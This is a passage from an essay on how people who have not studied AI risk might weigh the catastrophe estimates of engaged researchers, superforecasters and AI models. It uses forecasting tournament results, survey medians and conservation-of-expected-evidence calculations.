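The number of years someone has followed AI risk could also matter, because the sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations, and those take time to appear. A sceptic who followed the subject from 2023 onwards would have seen test results that were not yet available in the spring of that year.

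An AI safety course with more suitable applicants than places could run a longer experiment. Its organisers could choose among the applicants by lottery and ask all of them for their estimate of the risk of catastrophe before the course, then again one and three years later. All the applicants would have wanted to study the subject, so selection would affect both groups equally. Both groups would also see the same advances in AI and the same news, though some people who lost the lottery would find another course. A lasting difference between the groups would show that the course had changed people's estimates, but not whether the arguments or the new friends were responsible. To separate those effects, some of the winners would have to study alone.

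## What the link tells someone who has not studied the subject

Most people will never spend 80 hours on AI risk, as the median sceptic did in the eight-week project run by Rosenberg and colleagues. They can still ask whether to move towards the estimates of people who have thought about it for a long time. The argument for doing so is short:

1. People who have thought longest about AI risk know more about it than an outsider does.
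2. Knowing more about a subject makes a person's estimates more accurate.
3. So their estimates are better evidence than the outsider's own guess, and the outsider should move towards them.

One commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which covers the 2022 forecasting tournament, listed reasons to prefer the estimates of Samotsvety, the group whose discussion Sempere quoted, to those of the tournament's superforecasters. Two of the reasons were that Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer thinking about the question and had deeper technical expertise, though the commenter described both as guesses.

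Engaged people probably know more about AI risk whichever of the three explanations is right, because someone who took up the subject out of worry, or got their estimate from friends, may still have read a great deal. It's much less certain that their knowledge made their estimates more accurate. Lifelong supporters of a football team know far more about it than a stranger does, but they may still overrate its chances in the next match because they chose the team out of liking and watch it with other supporters.

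If selection explains the whole gap among AI researchers, the two groups simply began with different hunches, and an outsider has no reason to prefer either group's. If socialization explains it, the engaged group's estimates may come from a few influential people, and the outsider would do better to ask how those people reached their numbers.

Only the learning explanation supports the whole argument, and only if the learning is sound. Study may raise someone's estimate without making it more accurate if they have read mostly one side, or have pictured a catastrophe so often that it seems more likely.

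### Raising an estimate in advance

Outsiders can also ask what they would expect to think after studying the subject themselves. Carlsmith argues that people who expect to become more worried should already be more worried. His argument rests on a rule called conservation of expected evidence, under which a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each one is.

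If H is a catastrophe and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, the formula is

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

P(H | E) is the probability of a catastrophe if E turns up. The formula follows from the rules of probability, because any catastrophe happens either with E or without it.

Suppose an outsider who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% imagines spending a year studying the subject. They think there is a 50% chance that they would find the case for worry convincing and raise their estimate to 12%, and a 50% chance that they would find it weak and lower their estimate to 2%. The average of those two outcomes is 7%, which is inconsistent with their current 5%. If they trust this forecast, they should raise their estimate to 7% now, without reading anything.

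The rule applies to the average of the estimates an outsider might reach after studying, so an outsider who will probably become more worried doesn't always have to raise their estimate now. If they start at 5%, with an 80% chance of going up to 6% and a 20% chance of going down to 1%, the average is still 5%. Most people who study AI risk could therefore become more worried without giving outsiders any reason to change their estimates, as long as the others become much less worried.

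The rule also depends on people responding sensibly to what they learn. Someone who expects a timeshare presentation to convince them that the flat is a bargain shouldn't believe it now. Likewise, an outsider who expects study to mislead them should ignore whatever part of the expected rise in their estimate would come from a one-sided reading list or a wish to fit in with new friends. They also have to predict their own reaction, which may differ from the reactions of people who chose to study the subject.

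### From 5% towards 9%

To see how much the three explanations matter, take an outsider at 5% who learns that the median is 9% among researchers who have thought more about the subject. Let s be the share of the gap that comes from sound learning. Then

new estimate = 5% + s × (9% − 5%)

| Share of the gap that is learning | New estimate |
| --- | --- |
| All of it | 9% |
| A third of it | about 6.3% |
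| None of it | 5% |

Moving a third of the way in odds instead of percentage points gives 6.1%, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

The calculation uses both medians as reported, although rounded answers may have exaggerated the gap between them. It also assumes that the outsider resembles the researchers who had thought little about the subject, and would react to the same reading in the same way. Finally, it assumes that study raised estimates for good reasons. If a third of the gap came from study, but half of that third came from vivid scenarios that made catastrophe easier to imagine, the outsider should raise their estimate only to about 5.7%.

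People who have studied AI risk could give higher estimates than everyone else even if studying it lowers their estimates. Suppose the people who take up the subject start at 12% and study brings them down to 9%, while an outsider starts at 5%. If the evidence they found changed the outsider's odds by the same proportion, the outsider's estimate would fall to about 3.7%, further from the estimate of the people who had studied.

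Even if the whole gap is sound learning, it's unclear how outsiders who don't start at 5% should update. They could adopt 9% as the informed answer. Or they could multiply their own odds by about 1.9, which is how much the evidence would raise the odds of someone who went from 5% to 9%.

| Outsider's first estimate | If they adopt the informed answer | If they multiply their odds by 1.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
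| 0.1% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 9% | 9% |
| 15% | 9% | 25% |

The last row matters because the median in Rethink Priorities' American survey was about 15%. Someone who made that number up on the spot has no reason to keep it, and deferring to engaged AI researchers would make them less worried. Someone who says 15% because of evidence the researchers haven't considered should combine that evidence with what the researchers know, and their estimate might go up. Most members of the public probably made their number up. A person who says 5% may not have much reason for that number either, if they mean only that they can't rule out a catastrophe and would have been about as happy to say 1%.

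### Subject knowledge or a forecasting record

It matters much more whom the outsider listens to. Superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament, while *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. An outsider can't check who has been right before, as they could with weather forecasters, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions. They have to choose between people who know the subject and people who have forecast other things well.

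Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that subject experts have often forecast badly. In the 2023 survey, for example, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make informed guesses.

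The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that short-range questions would help show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. Typical individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

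But the experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on three tests of maths, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

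The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but they did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were closer only on AI, where progress was fast. They may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to be optimistic about how quickly their own field will advance. The four AI results also aren't independent tests, because all of them reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

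Participants who scored well on the short-range questions didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, the scores may be too noisy to show a weak relationship, but they give an outsider no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

Humanity's survival so far doesn't show whether the higher or lower forecasts are right either, because it fits both almost equally well. If the risk were the same every year until 2100, someone who in 2022 gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by then would have given humanity about a 99.9% chance of avoiding it until mid-2025. Someone who gave a 0.38% chance would have put that figure at about 99.99%.

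Predicting extinction also takes different knowledge from predicting a test score, because extinction depends on much more than how capable AI becomes. In the eight-week project, the sceptics were as confident as the concerned participants that very capable AI would arrive this century, but the two groups' estimates of catastrophe stayed far apart. A superforecaster can therefore be wrong about how fast AI improves and still have good reasons for a low estimate of catastrophe.

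But the speed of AI progress does matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of its expert panel from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures and treats slow and rapid progress as the only two possibilities. If they raise their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, their estimate of catastrophe should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. Forecasters who keep underestimating AI progress may therefore be underestimating the danger too.

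Most forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

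Being right about how fast AI will advance doesn't show that someone knows what it will do to humanity. If it did, outsiders should take their catastrophe estimates from AI company leaders. That would be odd, since those leaders have a commercial interest in how people see AI and a lot of control over how fast it advances.

AI systems are now another possible source of estimates. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the median forecast of four leading models for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, which was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. A few months earlier, human experts gave 2% and 5% on a similar question.

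An AI model's forecast may reflect selection and socialization among people, even though the model didn't take up the subject out of worry and has no colleagues to impress. It learned from text that people chose to write, and if worried people wrote most of the careful arguments, their influence will be in the forecast too. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the models have no more of a record of predicting extinction than people do.

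More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Smaller disasters will be less useful for judging which group forecasts better, because both groups think them likely. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

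### Deferring or judging the arguments

The case for deferring is strongest for people with little time. Someone who spends one weekend on the arguments will read whichever ones they find first, and their estimate will depend heavily on which ones those are. In the tournament, educated members of the public scored far below both superforecasters and experts, at a level that would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants. The median of many participants' forecasts was also much more accurate than a typical individual's. On short-range questions, at least, an outsider would have done much better to adopt the combined view of informed people than to trust their own.

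But an outsider who wants to defer still has to choose whom to defer to. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a novice can compare rival experts by their arguments, their credentials, how many other experts agree with them, their interests and their track records. For AI risk, the last four don't help much, so the outsider still has to judge the arguments, which deferring was meant to avoid. Both sides have impressive credentials and possible motives for bias, neither has a track record on extinction, and counting experts is misleading if many of them took their estimate from the same few sources.

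Outsiders who examine the arguments can update their own estimates when new evidence appears. If they work through Carlsmith's six steps, for example, they will know which step their estimate depends on most. When researchers show that AI systems do or don't seek power in harmful ways, these outsiders can change the relevant step and recalculate, while someone who only remembers "9%" has to wait for the experts to announce a new number. Independent judgement also helps everyone else, because a mistake can last a long time if nobody checks it.

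Outsiders may overrate their own verdict. They may stop at the first weak argument, which is the selection effect Trammell described, or accept the first strong one before hearing a reply. Some people follow the arguments and form an estimate, then lower it because they have probably heard a biased selection. This is reasonable, but they have to guess how much to lower it. If people who are worried about AI expect their listeners to make this adjustment, they have a reason to exaggerate.

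Conservation of expected evidence offers a more explicit way to combine other people's views. The concerned participants in the eight-week project ended at a median of 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Suppose an outsider thinks that, with enough study, they would end up agreeing with one group or the other. If they give the concerned group a 25% chance of winning them over for good reasons, their estimate now should be

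0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.12% ≈ 5.1%

To justify an estimate below 1%, someone who has not studied AI risk would have to be more than 95% sure that they would agree with the sceptics after studying it. Many outsiders who find the sceptics more convincing probably aren't that sure.

This method gives high estimates a lot of influence. If the outsider also allows a 5% chance that someone who puts catastrophe at 99% is right, that person alone adds almost five percentage points to the outsider's estimate, however poor their reasons. The outsider needs to look at the argument behind such an estimate before giving it any weight.
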